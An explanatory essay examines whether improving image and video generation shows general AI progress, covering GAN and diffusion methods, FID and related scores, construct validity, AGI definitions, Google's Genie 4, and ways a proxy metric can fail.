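# Image and video quality as a measure of general progress in AI

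## The claim that better images show better AI

Generative models are trained on examples to produce new images, videos or text that resemble them. The images have improved very quickly since 2014, and anyone can see the improvement without knowing how the systems work. Partly for that reason, researchers, journalists and forecasters often cite it as evidence that artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing in general. They are using image quality as a proxy, a substitute that is easier to measure, for general capability. General capability means ability across many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones.

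The best-known example is a row of five generated faces that the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow posted on Twitter on January 15, 2019, with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation." Goodfellow had led the invention of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of image generator, in 2014. The first face is a crude grey blur, and the last could pass for a photograph. The post, which Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces, linked to five papers, from Goodfellow's own 2014 paper to one from December 2018.

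Most of the row of faces was already a year old. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) had printed four faces from the first four of those papers. Goodfellow showed "3.5 Years of Progress on Faces" in his lecture slides, *Introduction to GANs* (2018), and credited Brundage's group. So the most famous picture of progress in image generation seems to have started in a policy report about security threats.

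Readers mostly took the row to show rapid progress. *Large scale GAN training for high fidelity natural image synthesis* (2019), a blog summary of a paper by Brock and colleagues, remarked that Goodfellow's posts "really bring home how fast things are improving", but didn't specify what "things" covers. A December 2018 article about the same line of work, *These faces show how far AI image generation has advanced*, called the pace of AI as a whole startling and said it was most obvious in images of faces. Mathpix noted that often only the most graphical advances in AI reach the mainstream media.

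Writers also reported the limits of these systems. The blog summary noted that the face network was trained on faces and could make nothing else. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Fake Celebrities Dreamed Up by AI* found a missing eyebrow and misplaced teeth among the 2017 faces. James Vincent of The Verge, quoted in Open Culture's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Realistic Photos of People, None of Whom Actually Exist* (2018), wrote that people could not yet doctor whatever image they liked with the same realism, and that the work took expertise and time.

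### How the pictures are made

A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks with opposed objectives. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set. As Goodfellow set it out, training pushes D's output towards 1 for a real image x and towards 0 for a generated one, while it adjusts G to push D(G(z)) back up towards 1. In the original formulation both networks work on a single quantity,

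V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average over many images. Training changes D to raise V and changes G to lower it. If everything goes perfectly, generated images follow the same distribution as real ones, and D outputs one half for every image.

V is a poor measure of image quality because it reflects how the two networks perform against each other while both are changing. According to a University of Toronto lecture on GANs, it is difficult to tell from the numbers whether training is making progress at all. That is probably one reason researchers relied so heavily on showing pictures.

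Diffusion models, which displaced GANs in most leading image generators in the early 2020s, work by removing noise. In training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε.

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t rises, so the last version is almost pure noise. A network estimates the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Training reduces the squared error of that estimate. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps, until an image remains. In text-to-image systems, the network also receives an encoding of the user's description, which affects its noise estimate at each step.

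Both methods aim to make the model's probability distribution similar to that of the data, as NYU's *Overview of Unsupervised Learning & Generative Adversarial Networks* puts it. Neither objective contains a term for anatomy, gravity, or the number of legs on a horse. A network learns about such things only because the knowledge helps it reproduce the statistics of the training images. Much of the argument depends on how much it has to learn to do this.

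Researchers score generated images using a feature extractor, a trained network that turns an image into a list of numbers. This is typically a network trained to sort photographs into categories. Researchers ignore its final output and use the numbers from a late layer, where two photographs of dogs are usually closer together than a dog and a bus. The standard score, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), is the distance between the statistics of these numbers for real and generated images, and lower is better. One of Goodfellow's 2018 slides used pictures to show less than two years of progress on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the next cited a state-of-the-art FID across ImageNet's thousand categories.

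### Image timelines in reports on AI

Brundage and colleagues were studying what attackers might soon do with AI, and they used the faces as part of their evidence that AI in general was advancing fast. A graph beside the faces showed that the best image recognition systems had gone from labelling around 70% of test images correctly to 98% in about five years, against a human benchmark of 95%. They called image generation "even more striking". They inferred that these developments, along with advances in games, speech and vehicle navigation, could serve as "early indicators of the potential of AI", since the techniques behind them had only recently attracted much attention and were often general-purpose. They concluded that it would not be surprising if AI systems soon became competent at a wider range of security-relevant tasks.

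In that argument, a realistic face matters because the method that produced it might work on something else. Brundage and colleagues also gave the main reason for doubt in the next paragraph, where they wrote that researchers often study a task widely because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks means less than it first seems to. They noted that much of robotics had changed far less over the same decade. They also listed several features that make a task promising for AI, including abundant examples of success and no need for a broader "world-model" or common sense. Producing a portrait from a large set of celebrity photographs arguably fits that description better than most tasks people would want a capable AI to do.

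In 2022 Max Roser extended the row to nine images, one for each year from 2014, in Our World in Data's *The brief history of artificial intelligence*. It begins with the pixelated face from 2014. Roser wrote that by 2017 AI systems could generate images that were hard to tell from photographs. Another face after that would have shown little further improvement, and the timeline later moves to other subjects. The 2020 image comes from the paper by Ho, Jain and Abbeel that made diffusion models competitive, and those for 2021 and 2022 come from text-to-image systems. The last image was generated from a prompt for a crowned Pomeranian on a king's throne with two tiger soldiers beside it.

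This is a real gain in ability, and a more interesting one than smoother skin, but it means the nine pictures do not lie on a single scale. The early ones differ in perceptual quality, which is how real an image looks, whatever it depicts, while the late ones differ mainly in what a user can ask for. The row of faces also begins with the first GAN paper, and any series that begins with a new method's first attempt is likely to look steep. Roser made a similar point about a chart of test scores in the same article, observing that the apparent speed of progress depends partly on when researchers began comparing machines with people.

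Roser put little weight on the pictures alone. He placed them between that chart, which covers tests from handwriting recognition to language understanding, and a set of jokes explained by PaLM, a Google language model. He saw all of this as rapid progress in AI capabilities and attributed it to growth in the computation used in training, which had doubled about every six months since around 2010. He found no sign that these trends would soon hit a limit, but he warned that AI models "can fail in surprising ways" outside tests. Another article from Our World in Data gives an example, a generated picture of a brown horse running through grass on what appear to be five legs, an error no human artist would make. The coat and grass in such a picture can look convincing even though the number of legs is wrong.

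The most recent of these documents is the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). It makes a bolder inference, stating that video generators are "no longer just producing realistic-looking content" and that some are "beginning to learn how the physical world actually works". Its evidence is a test of Veo 3, a Google DeepMind video model, across more than 18,000 generated videos, in which the model simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without being trained for those tasks. This inference rests on how objects behave in the videos, which is better evidence of knowledge about the world than how they look, though the evidence still covers only some abilities in some clips. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs*, a summary of the same report, lists generating coherent and realistic video among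 the things AI still struggled with.

The main chart in Stanford HAI's chapter compares AI with human performance on eleven benchmarks, including image classification, mathematics, software engineering and computer use, but none measures the quality of generated images. The chart covers tasks that allow structured evaluation against a human baseline, and it is hard to say what that baseline would be for producing a photograph. The report also gives a reason to distrust any single measure of AI overall. In 2025 a Google model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people.

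### Genie 4 and the road to general intelligence

People once made this claim about still pictures and now make it about simulated places. A world model predicts how a scene will change, especially in response to actions. A video world model makes these predictions as frames of video. When the user presses a key to turn left, the network computes the next frames from that action and the earlier frames, and it repeats this process many times a second. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, contrasts world models, which predict how space, time and physical forces will evolve, with language models, which predict the next word. Starling Lab (2026) tried Genie 3, Google DeepMind's previous system, on a historical photograph of the Dust Bowl and found that it never generates places the user doesn't visit. The scene stayed coherent for about thirty seconds,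 with consistent lighting and plausible buildings, before textures softened and the geometry began to break down.

Google DeepMind released the successor, Genie 4, on October 27, 2026. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced real-time simulation with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion, steered by the company's Gemini models. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, calls the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The page's reason is that agents trained and tested in more realistic environments are closer to working in the physical world.

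That reason concerns what a simulator is useful for, and Goodfellow (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, had already listed simulating possible futures for planning among the reasons to study generative models. But people can easily move from claiming that a simulator is useful to claiming that it is intelligent. NeurIPS's *Genie 3*, the abstract of a keynote talk at the machine-learning conference, used almost the same "stepping stone" phrase a year earlier, for the same reason, but also credited the model with "a rich understanding of the world" because of its water, lighting and ecosystems. When the Norwegian trade press covered Genie 4, the headline of Knudsen (2026), *Google mener dette verktøyet er et stort skritt mot kunstig, generell intelligens*, said that Google considered the tool itself a big step towards AGI.

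Eric Hal Schwartz objected within days, in TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'*. He called Genie 4 an extraordinary piece of technology but complained that Google could not announce an impressive achievement without bringing AGI into it. His main objection is in the headline: "creating convincing fake worlds doesn't mean AI understands the real one". Popular AI (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, raised a similar doubt that could be tested. It gave the example of a user who walks round a corner of a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower, and asked whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts what that world should look like next.

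The TechRadar objection is only partly valid as an answer to the sentence Google published, since pilots learn from flight simulators that understand nothing about flying. It does apply to the claim about understanding in the Genie 3 abstract. Even on the narrower reading, Google still has something to prove, because a simulator is useful only if it is right about the things the trainee has to learn. Google DeepMind acknowledges that objects in Genie 4 can shift or drift over time, that interactions between several independent agents remain hard to model, and that a session lasts around a minute. An agent that practises in a world where cups move by themselves may learn the wrong lesson about cups, however good they look. Researchers can settle how much this matters with tests that let agents act on a model's predictions.

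### The inference in three premises

Set out in full, the argument from better images to better AI needs three premises:

1. Scores track how good images look.
2. How good images look tracks what the model has learned about the world.
3. What the model has learned about the visual world tracks its general capability.

Someone who judges a row of faces by eye, without a score, doesn't need the first premise but has to rely on a handful of pictures that somebody selected. The TechRadar objection and the five-legged horse both count against the second premise. The third premise concerns the transfer from pictures to other abilities. Goodfellow recalled in Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* that he and his colleagues had not been trying to solve image generation for its own sake. Many of them saw it as practice that might help neural networks with other work, such as recognising who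 is in a photograph. That transfer was still a hope at that stage, and it needs evidence separate from the pictures.

The conclusion could be weak even if each premise is roughly true. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three links holds with a correlation of 0.8, which would count as strong in most fields. If each quantity depends only on its neighbour in the chain, the correlation between the score and general capability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from about −0.35 to 1. A direct comparison of image quality with general capability is therefore better evidence than a plausible argument for each link.

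How strong the links have to be depends on which of two conclusions one wants. The weaker is that visual progress is one symptom of general progress. For this it is enough that better images are more likely in a world where AI is advancing broadly than in one where it is not, so that the ratio

P(better images | general progress) / P(better images | no general progress)

is greater than 1. Shared causes could make it so. If the same growth in computation, the same training methods and the same investment drive both image generators and other systems, then one will tend to improve when the other does, even if no image generator knows anything useful outside its trade. Brundage and colleagues argued in roughly this way from general-purpose techniques, and Roser from training computation. The ratio shrinks towards 1 to the extent that image generators would have improved anyway, through better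 photographs to train on or tricks that help with nothing else.

The stronger conclusion is that visual progress measures general progress, so twice the improvement in images means roughly twice the improvement in AI, and a pause in one means a pause in the other. This fails for individual systems. The network behind the 2018 faces made near-photographic portraits and could do nothing else, while PaLM explained jokes but could not draw, so a ranking by image quality would put the face generator first. A defender has to restrict the claim either to systems that both generate images and do other work, or to the field as a whole over time. Even then, generated faces had become hard to tell from photographs by 2017, so a row of them extended to the present would change little over the years in which language models learned to write software and prove theorems.

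## What a valid measure of general capability must do

Psychologists had to measure qualities they could not observe, such as anxiety and intelligence, long before AI researchers did. They call such a quality a construct, and they measure it by giving people a test and then arguing that the scores reflect it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that researchers must investigate construct validity whenever no observable outcome fully defines the quality in question. No observable outcome fully defines general capability, so this requirement applies to tests of it.

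"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" describes a hypothetical questionnaire whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. Claiming that the questionnaire measures proneness to anxiety takes more evidence, because it might instead measure academic ambition, and ambitious students presumably sweat over exams too. In the example, scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68). They have almost no relation to social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

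People can read FID, the standard image-quality score, as a forecast of which pictures viewers will find realistic or as a sign of general capability. Supporting the first reading requires only a comparison with viewers' judgments, while supporting the second requires a whole pattern of results, including some low correlations. Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself, so the same FID could be a valid measure of realism and an invalid measure of AI progress.

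Messick named two main threats to validity. A test can be too narrow, leaving out important parts of what it is meant to measure, and its scores can vary for unrelated reasons. Image quality is too narrow as a test of general capability because it leaves out arithmetic, planning and memory. It is harder to say how much image quality varies for unrelated reasons, such as a better collection of training photographs.

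AI researchers came to these ideas late. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji et al., 2021) describes construct validity in machine learning as how well a benchmark, or standard test, fits the claim that researchers draw from it. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the benchmark articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those benchmarks were at least meant to measure capabilities, whereas nobody designed FID to measure general capability, so there is even less reason to assume that FID is valid for that purpose.

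How much evidence a claim needs depends on how far it goes beyond the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook requires little further evidence, but claiming that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert requires much more. Similarly, if a model generates convincing images of dogs, little further evidence might be needed to claim that it can do the same for cats, but far more is needed to claim progress in AI as a whole.

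### Convergent, discriminant and predictive validity

Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same quality. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, wanted those other measures to use independent methods, because two tests can agree just because they share a method. Two image scores that rely on the same feature extractor share that network's blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they capture realism. Agreement between FID and a panel of viewers would be better evidence. To support a claim about general capability, a ranking of systems by image score would have to resemble their ranking on quite different work, such as fixing software or solving unfamiliar puzzles.

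Discriminant validity means that a measure does not agree too closely with measures of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike studied in 1936. Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31 and generally correlated more strongly with tests of mental alertness, so there was no good reason to think that the test measured a separate ability. An image score would fail similarly if it tracked the sharpness of the training photographs more closely than it tracked success at other tasks.

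Cronbach and Meehl showed how to roughly estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant to creativity. Similarly, if an image score correlated at 0.60 with the sharpness of the training photographs, and sharpness were unrelated to general capability, then at least 36% of the variation in the score would be irrelevant to general capability.

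People who judge AI by how its output looks also need this check. Campbell and Fiske mention an older study in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63. E. L. Thorndike thought this unreasonably high and blamed a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the ratings of others. A viewer who credits a machine with intelligence because its pictures are beautiful may be making the same mistake.

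Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts something that researchers measure later. For example, researchers could rank a dozen systems by image score in January and check whether the ranking predicts their success on new, unrelated tasks in December. A score can predict well even if nobody can explain why. Cronbach and Meehl remarked that a block test may predict something an employer cares about, even though the employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks. Salaudeen and colleagues likewise accept that a score can be useful for prediction while researchers still argue about what it measures. That might be enough for a forecaster, but if nobody can explain the correlation, nobody can tell in advance when it will stop holding.

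### Rival accounts of general capability

Researchers also have to agree on what they are trying to measure. Cronbach and Meehl described two people who use the word "aggressiveness" differently. One means open assault and the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. Accounts of general capability differ in much the same way, and a good picture counts for more under some than under others.

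François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how hard it is to generalise from these to the tasks. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence under this definition, because a system with unlimited experience can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still generalise very little. A realistic picture of a horse is therefore weak evidence unless we know how many horses were in the model's training data. A more informative experiment would give the model a few pictures of an invented object and ask it to draw the object from a new angle.

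Chollet's account also has problems. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is the whole. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the set of puzzles Chollet built to apply his definition, may measure little more than aptitude for that type of puzzle. Neither objection undermines the point about experience, which is especially relevant to image generators because they learn from enormous collections of pictures.

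*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It divides cognition into ten domains, based on a theory of human intelligence, and gives each domain 10% of the total score. One domain is visual processing, in which perception counts for 4%, image and video generation 3%, visual reasoning 2%, and spatial scanning, such as finding a path through a maze, 1%. The sample requests for generation include a golden retriever playing in a park and a diagram of photosynthesis. An AI that could do everything except generate images and video would score 97%.

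On this scale GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Image generation rose from 0% to 2%, which accounts for 2 of the 30 points gained. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, which includes tasks such as mentally rotating a shape, so its ability to make pictures was well ahead of its ability to reason about them. These scores are coarse, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. They also caution against relying on the total, because a system could score 90% overall but zero for storing long-term memories, and would then have a kind of amnesia.

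*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates depth, which it calls performance, from breadth, which it calls generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. The "Competent" level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults and the "Expert" level at the 90th. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level, and a general system must also be able to learn new skills. The paper rates the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 as Expert narrow systems and ChatGPT as an "Emerging" general system, two levels lower. Producing better images would raise an image generator's performance without making it more general.

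In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this all-or-nothing treatment of generality and proposed five grades of it. Grades fit the history of image generation better, because a system that draws whatever a user describes is broader than one that can only make faces, though both are far from general. Google DeepMind, where most of the Morris group worked, has since added a taxonomy of the cognitive abilities an AGI should match, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). That brings its approach closer to that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Realism alone counts for very little on any of these accounts.

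### Components and indicators

Images could be good evidence of general capability even if they have a low weight in it. An ability is a component of general capability if it is part of what the term means, and an indicator if people can infer the level of the whole from it. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between tests that are samples of the behaviour they care about and tests that are signs of something else. A typing test is a sample of a typist's work, whereas the mercury in a thermometer is only a sign of heat. Cronbach and Meehl noted that a rising column of mercury does not look like a measure of hotness. People came to trust it because its readings agreed with touch, were more consistent, and were eventually explained by a physical theory.

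The weights that Hendrycks and colleagues chose show how little being a component guarantees. Their total can be written

T = 0.03 × I + 0.97 × R,

where I is the percentage a system earns of the marks for image generation and R is the percentage it earns of all the other marks. If I and R vary equally from system to system and are unrelated, the correlation between I and T is 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.97²), or about 0.03. Image generation would then be a small component and a nearly useless indicator. If I and R instead correlated at 0.8, image generation would be a good indicator, and it would still be one if Hendrycks and colleagues removed it from the total altogether. People who cite generated faces as a sign of progress need only this second possibility. They can consistently hold that drawing is no part of intelligence.

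### Four ways a proxy can fail

A proxy can work well for years and then fail. Imagine a forecaster who follows one company's AI systems. Each has a picture score from 0 to 100 and a capability score, which is the percentage it completes of a large set of varied tasks, none of which involves making pictures. The company doubles its computation every year. Over four years its systems score 20, 40, 60 and 80 for pictures and 10, 20, 30 and 40 for capability. The forecaster concludes that capability is always half the picture score. The correlation so far is perfect, but the rule could then go wrong in any of these ways:

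| Reason for the failure | Picture score | Predicted capability | Actual capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper route to a high score | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| Saturation | 100 | 50 | 70 |
| Optimisation of the score itself | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| A shared cause that stops being shared | 80 | 40 | 70 |

In the cheaper route, a rival company trains a small network only on well-chosen photographs of the subjects in the picture test. The network scores 80 but can do almost none of the other tasks. Messick called this "construct-irrelevant easiness", and one of his examples was a sight-reading exercise in which some performers already know the piece. The face generators of 2018 were roughly this sort of system. Testing the rival's network on unfamiliar subjects would expose much of the shortcut.

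A measure is saturated when better systems no longer score higher than worse ones. The original company's fifth system scores 100 for pictures and 50 for capability, so the rule still holds. The next two reach 60 and 70 for capability, but no picture score can exceed 100, so the rule gives 50 for all three. A forecaster who mistook the flat picture score for a pause in AI would miss 20 points of progress. Statisticians call a related problem restricted range. As Salaudeen and colleagues explain, when all the scores are nearly the same, researchers have trouble detecting how they relate to anything else.

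According to the usual form of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose the company trains 100 variants of its third system, each with slightly different settings. The original scored 60 for pictures and 30 for capability. The scoring method rewards some harmless quirks, so the variants' picture scores scatter around 60 with a standard deviation of 8. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the company can expect its best variant to score about 60 + 2.5 × 8 = 80 for pictures, with capability still at 30.

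This can happen without cheating, and developers can optimise FID in much the same way. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test that pupils have been coached for remains a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching also improves their schoolwork, but is a poor one if it improves only their test scores. The equivalent check for the company's variants is whether the settings that raise the picture score also raise anything else.

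The rule worked because extra computation raised both scores, not because skill at making pictures contributed to the other abilities. Its remaining failure occurs when the extra computation goes to only one of the two. After the fourth year, the company gives all its additional computation to agents that write software. Three years later, capability has risen from 40 to 70, but the picture score is still 80, so the rule misses the gain. If the company had put all the additional computation into pictures instead, the picture score would have reached 100 in one year with capability still at 40, and the rule would have indicated a gain that hadn't happened.

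Language models show evidence of a shared cause of this kind. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that a standard statistical method for extracting common abilities from many benchmark scores produced a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Cronbach and Meehl had a similar worry about children's intelligence tests. Test designers select items partly because older children do better on them, but an item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren would be suspect. A correlation between image scores and other abilities could likewise reflect little more than the size of the systems or the year companies built them.

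Saturation and the divided budget produce similar results. In both cases capability rises while the picture score stays flat, at 100 in the first and at 80 in the second. A score stuck at its maximum points to saturation. A score stuck at 80 could mean either, because a real test can stop distinguishing between systems below its maximum, for example if some of its questions are faulty. A harder picture test would show which explanation is right. If newer systems do better on it than older ones, the original test was saturated. If they do no better, the pictures have stopped improving, and the forecaster needs to find out what the computation was used for instead.

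## What sample-quality scores compute and when they mislead

The argument that better images show better AI first assumes that scores track how good images look. Early evidence for this assumption was fairly strong, and the assumption still holds for large differences in quality. It mostly fails for the best current generators because of how researchers calculate the scores.

### From the Inception Score to FID

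The Inception Score is high when Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories, confidently assigns each generated image to one category and the images as a whole cover many categories. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, give the formula as

IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) ‖ p(y) ) ] ),

where p(y|x) is the set of category probabilities for one image x, p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all the images, and KL measures how much p(y|x) differs from p(y).

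With a thousand categories, the score runs from 1 to 1,000. The calculation uses no real images, so a generator that made one recognisable picture for each category, over and over, would score 1,000. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to correct this. Researchers usually calculate it in four steps:

1. Generate 50,000 images, and collect real images to compare them with. For ImageNet, the real images are the training set.
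2. Run every image through Inception-v3 and keep the 2,048 numbers from the layer just before the final classification.
3. For each set of images, calculate the mean of these numbers and their covariance, a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together.
4. Treat each set as a multidimensional bell curve with that mean and covariance, and calculate the distance between the two curves.

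The formula for the last step is

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr( C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½ ),

where m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of the real images, m₂ and C₂ are those of the generated images, and Tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

If Inception-v3 produced only one number per image, the covariance would be an ordinary variance, and the formula would reduce to (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Suppose the real images had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated images had mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The distance would be (0 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 2, with half coming from the difference in means and half from the generated images varying too much. The distance alone doesn't show that split. It also doesn't show whether the generated images vary too much or too little, since it would still be 2 if the standard deviations were swapped.

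Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities with blur, black rectangles, swirls, random noise and other distortions. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, whereas the Inception Score sometimes fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. They also showed generated faces with FIDs from 500 down to 3. These tests are good evidence that large falls in FID accompany visible improvement, though blur and black rectangles are much cruder than the faults of a modern generator.

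### Separating fidelity from diversity

A generator can fail by making unrealistic images, or by making realistic images of too few things. FID combines these failures in one number, while precision and recall measure fidelity and diversity separately. The usual method draws a ball around each real image in feature space, the space of the extractor's numbers. Each ball extends to the image's k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the generated images. A generator that made the same realistic image of a dog every time would have a precision of about 1 and a recall near 0.

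The main problem with this method is that the balls can be too large. Even neighbouring images can be far apart in feature space, so the balls include large regions that contain no realistic images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) encoded 5,000 images in compressed form, added increasing amounts of noise to the codes, and decoded them. The damage to the images became visible, but precision and recall both stayed at 1.00.

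One proposal replaces the balls used to compute precision with the Chamfer distance. Its fidelity part is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and its coverage part is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the noise test, the fidelity distance rose at every step, from 31.38 to 34.96. This is a clear improvement on precision, but the distances still depend on the feature extractor, and a generator that had memorised its training images could get a perfect score when compared with them.

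### Kernels, richer features and video

The features of real images do not follow the bell curve that FID assumes. Inception-v3 learned to separate a thousand categories, so its features should form many clusters. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) applied three standard statistical tests to the features of 30,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, and all three strongly rejected the bell curve.

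KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses the same features without assuming a bell curve. It relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar the features of two images are. If x and x′ are real images and y and y′ are generated ones, the distance is

E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

KID adds the average similarity within each of the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, so it is zero when the sets follow the same distribution. FID tends to be too high when researchers calculate it from few images, by an amount that depends on the generator, whereas KID's estimate is correct on average at any sample size. But KID's kernel is a polynomial of degree three. As Chen (2026) points out in *What FID Hides*, two different distributions therefore have a KID of zero if they have the same means, covariances and third-order statistics.

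Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which changes both the kernel and the features. It uses a Gaussian kernel, which can in principle detect any difference between two distributions of features. The features come from CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Inception-v3 was trained on about a million photographs, most showing one prominent object.

The features probably matter more than the kernel. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full version of Muse, a text-to-image model, with a version they stopped early to make its pictures worse. Human raters chose the full version in 92.5% of comparisons, but its FID was worse, at 21.40 against 18.42. Its KID was also worse, even though KID does not assume that the features follow a bell curve, and only CMMD scored the full version as better.

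For video, researchers use FVD (Fréchet Video Distance), which applies the same formula as FID to features from I3D, a network trained to recognise actions in clips. FVD only partly registers faults in motion, which it was meant to catch and which a score based on separate frames would miss. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) re-examines an experiment in which Ge and colleagues made two sets of distorted clips from real videos. The distortion was equally severe in both sets, but in one it was the same in every frame, and in the other it changed from frame to frame, so the clips flickered. FVD barely penalised the flicker, though it became more sensitive when Ge and colleagues replaced I3D with VideoMAE-v2, a newer video network. A low FVD based on I3D is therefore better evidence about how the frames look than about how things move.

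### Better scores without better images

FID depends only on means and covariances, so any two sets of images that share them have a distance of 0. For example, a set of numbers that is half −1 and half +1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same as a standard bell curve. But most of the bell curve's values lie between −1 and +1, where the set has none.

Vashist and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one pentagon of points represents real data and another represents generated data. The points are clearly in different places, but the two pentagons have the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is a perfect 0. Precision and recall are also perfect, at 1, because every point falls inside a ball around some point of the other pentagon.

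Chen showed that something similar can happen with actual images. Chen took 512 small images of random noise and adjusted them to match the mean and covariance of ImageNet photographs in Inception-v3's feature space. They still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for real photographs. Even the real photographs scored badly because 512 images are far too few for a reliable FID, but the noise should not have beaten them at any sample size.

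Researchers have known since at least 2022 that a plausible generator can get a score it doesn't deserve. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues studied generated faces. ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception-v3 tends to classify portraits by whatever else is in them, such as seat belts, bow ties and mortarboards. A face generator's FID therefore depends heavily on whether such objects appear as often as they do in real photos. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also mapped which parts of the pictures affected FID most and found that they were typically outside the face.

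They then tested how far they could lower FID without changing the generator. They made 250,000 faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN from NVIDIA, and sampled 50,000 of them with probabilities chosen to minimise FID. The score fell 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78. They remarked that a fall of about that size would normally count as a major breakthrough and be obvious in the pictures, but they could find no clear improvement. When they recalculated the distance with CLIP features, it fell by only 4.3%.

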